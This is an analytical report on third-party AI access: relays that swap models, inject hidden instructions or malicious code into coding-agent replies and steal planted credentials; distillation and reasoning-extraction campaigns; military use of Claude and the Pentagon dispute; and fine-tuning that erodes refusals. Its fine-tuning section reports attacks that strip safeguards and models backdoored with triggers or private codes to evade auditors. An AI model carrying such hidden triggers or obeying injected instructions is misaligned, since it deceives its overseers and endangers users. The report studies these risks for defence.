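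Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They may have inflated the count or added hidden instructions to the customer's request. These instructions could weaken or strengthen the model's safeguards without the customer knowing.

### What substitution does to a usage policy

When a relay sells GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, OpenAI's usage policy does not apply because the customer is not using an OpenAI model. The request never reaches OpenAI's classifiers, and any refusals result from how GLM-4-9B's own developer trained it. That developer's licence may restrict some uses, but the customer does not know the licence is relevant.

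A company that builds a product on a relay therefore cannot reliably tell its customers whose rules it follows. If a hospital's software supplier buys "Claude" through a relay, it may carefully apply Anthropic's requirements for medical uses to a model that Anthropic never tested.

Substitution also makes safety evidence unreliable. Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests through the relays and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one type of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through the relays. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one relay and 0.02 through the official API. A researcher who tests a model through a relay could therefore overestimate or underestimate the developer's safeguards.

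### Relays that alter the reply

A relay can also use the right model and then change its answer. This is most dangerous for coding agents, which are programs that run commands the model returns, for example to install software on the programmer's computer. If a relay rewrites a command, the agent may run the altered version with all the programmer's permissions.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often third-party services that provide model access attack their users. They bought access to 28 paid services on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and collected 400 free ones from public communities, according to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026). They put working login details in their requests as bait. Nine services, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used or tried the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet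 whose private key it had seen. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that two services adapted their behaviour to avoid detection.

About 2% of the services tampered with code, which is a serious risk for anyone who uses one daily. The test could not detect a service that copied a password and waited to use it. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 replies, but this is compatible with the 2% result because they sent isolated, harmless requests and excluded relays that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface.

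The developer's records do not help the victim much. The relay changed the command after Claude wrote it, so Anthropic would have a log of only the harmless original.

Developers could fix this by digitally signing every reply, so that the customer's software could detect any change. A signature that covered the model's name would also expose substitution. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, no major provider offered such signatures when Liu and colleagues did their study. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) suggests running a router's software inside a protected part of the processor, where customers could verify that nobody had altered it. Relays that profit from cheating would not adopt this, even if honest routers did.

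### Distillation through relays

Some buyers want a model's answers as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Uren describes, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures.

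| Teacher | Accused company | Scale | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Claude | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | As above |
| Claude | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | As above |
| Claude | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| OpenAI models | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July 2026 | 4,000 on those days; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

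Relays make distillation campaigns hard to spot. Anthropic found that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. The Alibaba figures work out at roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary programmer might send. To detect a campaign, Anthropic therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests, and it may not see all of them if some are on a cloud platform that does its own monitoring.

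Outsiders cannot check most of the accusations. Anthropic says it matched request data to specific DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the data. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its claim about Moonshot. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Chinese government rejects the accusation that Moonshot distilled US models to build Kimi K3 and argues that distillation is common in both countries. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so OpenAI's busiest days of suspicious traffic came too late to contribute to it.

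### What the student model inherits

Distillation is meant to improve a model's abilities beyond the examples it is trained on. If a company collects a million programming problems with Claude's solutions and trains its own model to produce similar ones, its model becomes better at programming, including at tasks that were not in the data.

Claude's usage policy does not apply to a model distilled from Claude, because the policy is a contract about using Claude itself. People who use the distilled model have agreed only to its developer's terms, if there are any. Copyright does not impose the missing restrictions either. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that distillation does not copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software, and that it is therefore inaccurate to call distillation theft.

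A model distilled from Claude also lacks Claude's classifiers and account monitoring, which run on Anthropic's or a cloud platform's computers. It could learn to refuse requests if its training data contained many refusals, but someone collecting programming solutions has little reason to ask for bomb designs and would probably delete any refusals as useless. Anthropic says that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards.

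This argument is plausible, but Anthropic's post includes no tests of the resulting models, and the student model's developer can add its own safety training. The stronger point is that Anthropic has no say in whether the developer does so, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either the teacher's complete reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers normally see, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). The students trained on the complete reasoning generally scored much higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore limits what distillers can gain, but they can still copy the visible answers.

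OpenAI has become better at hiding its models' reasoning. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI used six AI models of its choosing as the attackers, and real distillers may find methods that those models did not.

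### Bans and identity checks

Developers mostly respond by closing accounts. According to Xinzhiyuan, OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and tries to remove whole networks at once. It says it aims to leave distillers with less data, obtained later and at a higher cost, which is a realistic goal. Banning a single account achieves little if it costs a relay almost nothing, but banning a whole pool of accounts interrupts service to every relay that depends on it.

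Bans on this scale must also hit some people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published how many of its bans it reverses.

Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. But Uren describes sellers who forge identity documents and, when that fails, travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass the check in person. A real person then opens the account, but somebody else uses it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that such recruitment can exploit the people who provide their biometric data.

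Developers could also block the relays' servers. Team Cymru gave the affected companies the addresses it had found. The list goes out of date quickly because operators can move to new addresses, but it may help a developer connect accounts that seemed unrelated. OpenAI's new approval rule for routers should make it somewhat easier to act against relays that sell openly.

### Legal action and sanctions

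A lawsuit over terms of use might fail for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give, and many relay operators are hard to sue because they are anonymous and live outside the United States. The US government has other options. On 22 April 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and allow sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the White House issued a memorandum the next day promising to share information with developers and help coordinate their defences. Another Just Security article proposes escalating in phases, using the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (the Entity List) and financial sanctions.

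Writers in *Lawfare*, a US publication on law and national security, disagree about how much this could achieve. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman call the resale illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to act against the resellers. Uren expects government disruption to have limited effect because the trade is too profitable and involves too many people. Uren thinks acting against particular companies is more promising. Alibaba, for example, has something to lose because its shares trade in New York. But the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List in June and held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

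Sanctions on a large company might reduce its distillation, but they would do little to stop a student from buying cheap access to Claude through a relay, or a relay from tampering with code. Action against resellers could affect all of these, but the government would have to find the operators and keep finding new ones.

US developers also have a consistency problem. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. The practices differ in that the distillers also used fraudulent accounts. The objection is harder to answer when a company pays for ordinary access and breaks only the rule against training competing models.

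### Whether regional bans create the market

Many relay customers want models for purposes that usage policies allow. Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the customers. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat researchers' use of relays as misconduct in itself. Most of the researchers whose papers they examined worked in places with restricted access, such as China. If these customers could buy from Anthropic directly, they would not have to expose their prompts and passwords to an anonymous seller.

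The bans also reduce what developers know about their users. If a thousand Chinese students had their own accounts, Anthropic could monitor, warn or ban each of them. Behind a relay they look like a few heavy users, and their harmless requests make distillers' requests harder to detect. Their payments to the relays also help finance the networks that distillers use.

But lifting the bans would not end the market. Relays that use stolen cards or free credits would still charge far less than the official prices, and people in supported countries have the same reason to use them. Wu and colleagues found ten discount services with English interfaces that they could use from the United States and pay for by credit card or PayPal. A company that wants to distil Claude would still need to disguise itself, because Anthropic bans distillation by competitors everywhere. China's own regulations on AI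 services might also prevent official sales.

Opening access would probably move many ordinary users to safer sellers and leave relays with fewer, more suspect customers, which would make abuse easier to detect. It would also give Chinese companies legal access to models that Anthropic withholds for national security reasons. The relays already undermine that restriction, though at some cost and inconvenience to the companies that use them. A developer could reasonably keep its strongest models restricted and sell older ones more widely, since a student who needs help with a program rarely needs the newest model.

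## Military and government use through contractors

When the US military used Claude through authorised contractors, Anthropic could not see the prompts, and the rules that applied were not the ones on its website. Anthropic can still read prompts that reach its API through a relay, although the relay hides its customers.

### How a model reaches a classified network

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Also in 2024, Palantir announced it would offer Claude inside its platform.

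According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

Anthropic trained Claude and handed it to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then ran their own security tests. A contractor such as Palantir connected the approved model to its software, which analysts could use on a classified network cut off from the public internet. After the hand-over, Anthropic could not read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could change Claude's behaviour only by training a new version, which the customer would again test before using.

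Claude Gov also lacked the commercial version's real-time blocking. It had only a tool that gave prompts a risk score, and Anthropic could not see the scores. AWS looks for breaches of the developer's policy on its commercial cloud, but Lin calls the policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". The refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model were the only technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

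### Exceptions for governments

Developers have good reasons to treat some government customers differently. A public health agency may need to ask about dangerous pathogens, and an army needs to ask about weapons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

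Anthropic used a separate policy for military work, which its platform partners accepted. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic's published policy is much stricter. It forbids battlefield management and any software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", so someone who read only the website would misjudge what the military could do with Claude.

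OpenAI requires its review and approval before anyone uses its models for national security or intelligence purposes. Outsiders rarely see what it has approved. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

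In one of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng summarises the dispute that followed. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says none of its current contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. But The Intercept's request had excluded drafts. A Justice Department lawyer also confirmed that the document was signed and in force, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

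It is unclear who is right. The wording matters because trained refusals are the only safeguard that still works on a network the developer cannot access. A developer that agreed to minimise them would rely almost entirely on the customer's promises.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

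This works like a flow-down clause in reverse, because the end user had enough bargaining power to impose its own term on its suppliers. A developer that accepts the term gives up most of its usage policy for that customer, because much of what these policies forbid is legal.

### The Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. An unnamed senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive about this in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied it, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

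On a podcast, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave an account similar to the official's. He recalled worrying that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next operation, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

Lin's order supports only part of this account. Michael said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The government's records do not show whether the concern was technical, legal or moral, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also wrote that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's main contractor "clearly permitted" the use.

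Claude's role in the raid has been widely reported, but no public document confirms it. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude, and the purpose of the question remains in dispute. If the executive did ask, that fits Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see this for itself.

### The ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

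Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even for work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

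### Claude in the Iran war

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

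Anonymous sources first disclosed Claude's place in Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people who said Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven was helping the military find and rank targets in Iran. According to Startmag, an Italian news site, the Post also reported that the military used Maven to strike as many as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

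Michael has since largely confirmed the connection. In September he told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). None of this shows what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

The most serious case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

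Amodei's statement is believable because Anthropic could not read the military's prompts. For the same reason, Anthropic could not tell whether the military was following Anthropic's rules. Palantir's statement is hard to assess until the Pentagon publishes its findings. Software can work as designed and still recommend a bad target if its data is old.

Even a full investigation might not find a breach of Anthropic's policy. If an officer approved the strike, it was probably not "lethal autonomous warfare", however little time the officer spent checking the recommendation. A rule that depends on human judgement is difficult to enforce from outside, and Anthropic did not know which decisions its model had influenced.

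Anthropic also had no quick way to punish a breach. It could end its contracts or withhold new versions, but it could not switch off the model the military already had. The Pentagon could not stop using Claude quickly either. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work to other models by 10 September.

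### The Israeli military and Microsoft

A cloud company can sometimes enforce a rule against a military customer when the developer can't. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military got the OpenAI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

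In August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry, saying its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft based the decision on its own business records and did not read the customer's data.

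OpenAI's usage policy should have covered the use of its models on Azure, but it had no visible effect on the outcome. Microsoft enforced its own terms, mainly because of what the customer was storing. OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to act on a breach of OpenAI's policy.

Microsoft acted only after journalists had published their findings, and its action affected particular services, not the whole relationship. Microsoft could disable a service remotely, but Anthropic had no such control over a model on the Pentagon's classified network, and Palantir would have had to confront one of its most important customers.

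### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's ban in two courts because Hegseth had based it on two laws. Lin considered the older law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She ruled in August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company, but wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

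On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the supplier's motives do not matter. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

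That reasoning could affect any developer that builds its usage policy into its model. If training a model to refuse certain military tasks counts as manipulating it, a developer's most durable safeguard becomes legal grounds for excluding the developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

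For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but contractors may use Claude in work for other customers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

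### Who should set the limits

The government mainly argues that Anthropic should not decide how the military fights because nobody elected it, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

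The official who spoke to Axios also argued on practical grounds that it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to either rule. A commander could hardly accept that in the middle of an operation. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

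Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of Claude, which it told the Pentagon could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. An aircraft manufacturer may likewise refuse to certify a plane for an untested manoeuvre without claiming command of the air force. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law might do little to protect Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

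These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. A government can decide what its forces may lawfully do, and a company can decline to supply its product for some of those activities. The government can then buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has. The designation went further by allowing the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, and the full appeals court may yet have to decide whether that was lawful.

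Anthropic's position is weaker on verification, because its own two restrictions were promises it could not check. Amodei nevertheless called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. To verify the restrictions, Anthropic would need someone with a security clearance to examine the risk scores and a sample of prompts, and to report breaches without revealing operations. The Pentagon might accept an independent government inspector more readily than Anthropic's staff, and using one would also address the objection that a private company should not supervise the military.

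## Hosted fine-tuning

On the Pentagon's classified network, the refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude were the only technical safeguard. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the customer means no harm and doesn't notice. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs this training on its own servers, so it has several chances to catch the problem.

### From upload to deployment

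Suppose an online furniture shop wants a model that answers complaints the way its best staff do. It has 5,000 old emails and the replies its staff wrote. A hosted job goes roughly like this:

1. The shop uploads the emails and replies as a file of example conversations.
2. The provider may scan the file for harmful content and reject the job.
3. The provider's servers train the model, adjusting its weights so that its replies come closer to those of the staff.
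4. The provider may test the tuned model, for instance by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers.
5. The provider either runs the tuned model for the shop or lets the shop download it.
6. If the provider runs the model, it can monitor requests and replies.

In the third step, many services train only a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. This method, called LoRA, is faster and needs less infrastructure but often gives lower-quality output (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, says its version can match ordinary fine-tuning.

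The second and fourth steps vary between providers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists data filters, tests of the tuned model and monitoring during use as the current defences. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* treats automatic evaluation after training as optional. Google's tuning guides explain how to measure the model's performance on the customer's task. They don't describe a safety test, though Google may still run one.

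Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from feedback on them. According to an AWS announcement from February 2026, this takes only a small set of prompts. A data filter therefore has less to examine. The filter would also have to check how the customer scores the answers, since a scoring rule could reward forbidden behaviour even if every prompt looked harmless.

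### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI and Google fine-tune their own closed models for customers, and Amazon fine-tunes a Claude model on Bedrock. Platforms such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Tinker fine-tune open-weight models.

The choice of closed models to fine-tune is shrinking. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* found that OpenAI let customers tune GPT-4.1 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, but not GPT-5, its flagship at the time. OpenAI is now winding down self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it stopped new jobs for organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on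 14 January, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day can use it for about a week.

OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the change. A customer who posted OpenAI's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Since the timeline covers only the self-serve platform, OpenAI may still tune models for individual customers under negotiated contracts.

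Google still offers fine-tuning for a fairly recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of the model as generally available from 20 November 2026. Google released three Gemini 4 models that month, but the notes do not list tuning for any of them.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that customers can tune in a single US region. It also lists several of Amazon's Nova models and seven versions of Llama. In February 2026, AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight models.

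A furniture shop that has never tuned a model therefore cannot start with OpenAI. It can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash on Google's cloud, or Nova, an old Claude model or various open models on Amazon's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still let customers tune some closed models, but not their strongest ones. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a highly capable model will probably have more success with open weights.

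### Whose rules cover the tuned model

A fine-tuned model is usually subject to both the base model developer's rules and the platform's. The contract determines how the two sets of rules interact and what the customer may export from the platform.

Anthropic's contract covers fine-tuning only in a short clause of its *Service Specific Terms*. Under the clause, Anthropic "may offer" the service, and the training data remains the customer's. The clause also exempts fine-tuning from Anthropic's general ban on using its service to train models, as long as the training is solely for the customer's use of that service. It does not specify who owns the tuned model or give the customer a right to export it. Anthropic's usage policy still applies because the customer is still using Claude, but on Bedrock only AWS can check the training data.

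Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires a customer who tunes another company's open model on Tinker to follow both that model's licence and Tinker's acceptable use policy. The licence is an agreement between the customer and the model's developer, and Thinking Machines is not a party to it. The developer cannot sue under Thinking Machines' terms, because they have no third-party beneficiaries. But Tinker's policy forbids violating third-party terms, so Thinking Machines can suspend a customer who breaks the base model's licence.

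Thinking Machines Lab also publishes its own models under a separate policy, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers "any modified version" of the weights and overrides the Tinker terms if the two conflict. A company that builds a product on a tuned version is responsible for its users' compliance. The policy also forbids attempts to remove a model's safeguards in order to produce prohibited content, so a company that weakens refusals by accident has probably not broken that rule.

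| | Claude under Anthropic's terms | Another company's open model on Tinker | Thinking Machines' own model on Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Anthropic's usage policy and the cloud platform's terms | The model's licence and Tinker's policy | The model policy and Tinker's terms |
| Owner of the base model | Anthropic | The model's developer | Thinking Machines |
| Owner of the customer's changes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Thinking Machines makes no claim to them |
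| Right to export the tuned model | None given | Yes, for open models that Tinker lists as downloadable | Only if Thinking Machines has released the weights or agreed in writing |

The choice of base model can change what a company may do with its product. OpenAI's policy would not allow the call-centre vendor to let a manager rank staff by mood. Thinking Machines forbids inferring workers' emotions only when the system relies on biometric data, so a ranking based on written transcripts might be allowed. Another clause would still prohibit the employer from leaving decisions about people's jobs to the model.

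Tinker's policy bars customers from uploading health information, financial information and other sensitive data. A hospital that tuned a model on patient notes would break the standard terms, and a furniture shop that tuned one on its emails would first have to remove any bank details. A negotiated enterprise agreement can override these terms.

Once a customer downloads a tuned model, Tinker's policy has much less effect. The policy covers use of the service and the text that passes through it, so it probably doesn't cover what a model writes on the customer's own computer. The terms let customers use downloaded models for their "lawful purposes", subject to the base model's licence. Thinking Machines can suspend an account immediately, and a customer it expels for a breach loses the thirty days that other departing customers get to retrieve their files, but neither penalty matters much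 to someone who already has the weights.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

The shop's 5,000 examples all show an assistant helping a customer, and none shows it refusing a request for a bomb design. Training rewards the model for sounding more like the staff but doesn't penalize it for also becoming more willing to help with bombs.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusals depend on a mechanism close to the model's output, which routes harmful requests towards a refusal, and that ordinary training disrupts it. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings or the mathematical shape of the problem that training solves. A provider could remove the unusual examples before training if they cause most of the damage, or limit the settings if those are the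 main cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* claims to explain why refusals are recoverable as well as fragile, which would favour repairing the model after training.

According to Egler and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten training examples with no harmful content were enough to make a model answer harmful questions of all kinds, including how to make weapons. Qi and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning can have unintended side effects on safety.

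More recent experiments have produced similar results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. This is fairly good evidence that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, because arithmetic has nothing to do with any forbidden use. It does not show how much safety a large commercial model would lose.

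*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that deliberate attacks through commercial fine-tuning services could entirely remove the safeguards of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers tune. By that time, AI companies had often added moderation to these services. Gemini 3.8 Flash came later, so it is unclear how well its refusals would survive such attacks.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that do not appear in the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on code with security holes became malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice in a single field can have a similar effect. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to act like an assistant that would knowingly give such answers. Context seems to matter, since training on insecure code written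 for educational purposes did not have this effect.

Emergent misalignment is hard to prevent with a usage policy. A software company may have an innocent reason to upload flawed code, and the data contains no request for a weapon or a scam. The tuned model may then behave badly when a user asks about something unrelated. A provider that tested the model only on programming tasks would miss this behavior.

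### What screening, testing and monitoring catch

A data filter can reject a file full of bomb designs, and it stops people who don't know how to hide what they are doing. It has trouble when each example is harmless on its own, like the ten examples Qi and colleagues used.

Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could do better at detecting malicious fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight malicious models and five innocent ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The malicious datasets all got past ordinary content moderation. The innocent jobs included deliberately hard cases, such as training on Kashmiri text and protein data. For each job, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated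 each audit twenty times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Share of malicious audits detected, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and tuned models | 1.4% |
| The standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

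The low figure for the standard benchmark shows the limits of testing a model after training. Some of the malicious models behaved well unless a request contained a particular trigger or used a private code learned in training. An auditor was unlikely to guess either without reading the training data. After reading it, the auditor could write test requests in the same code and see whether the model answered.

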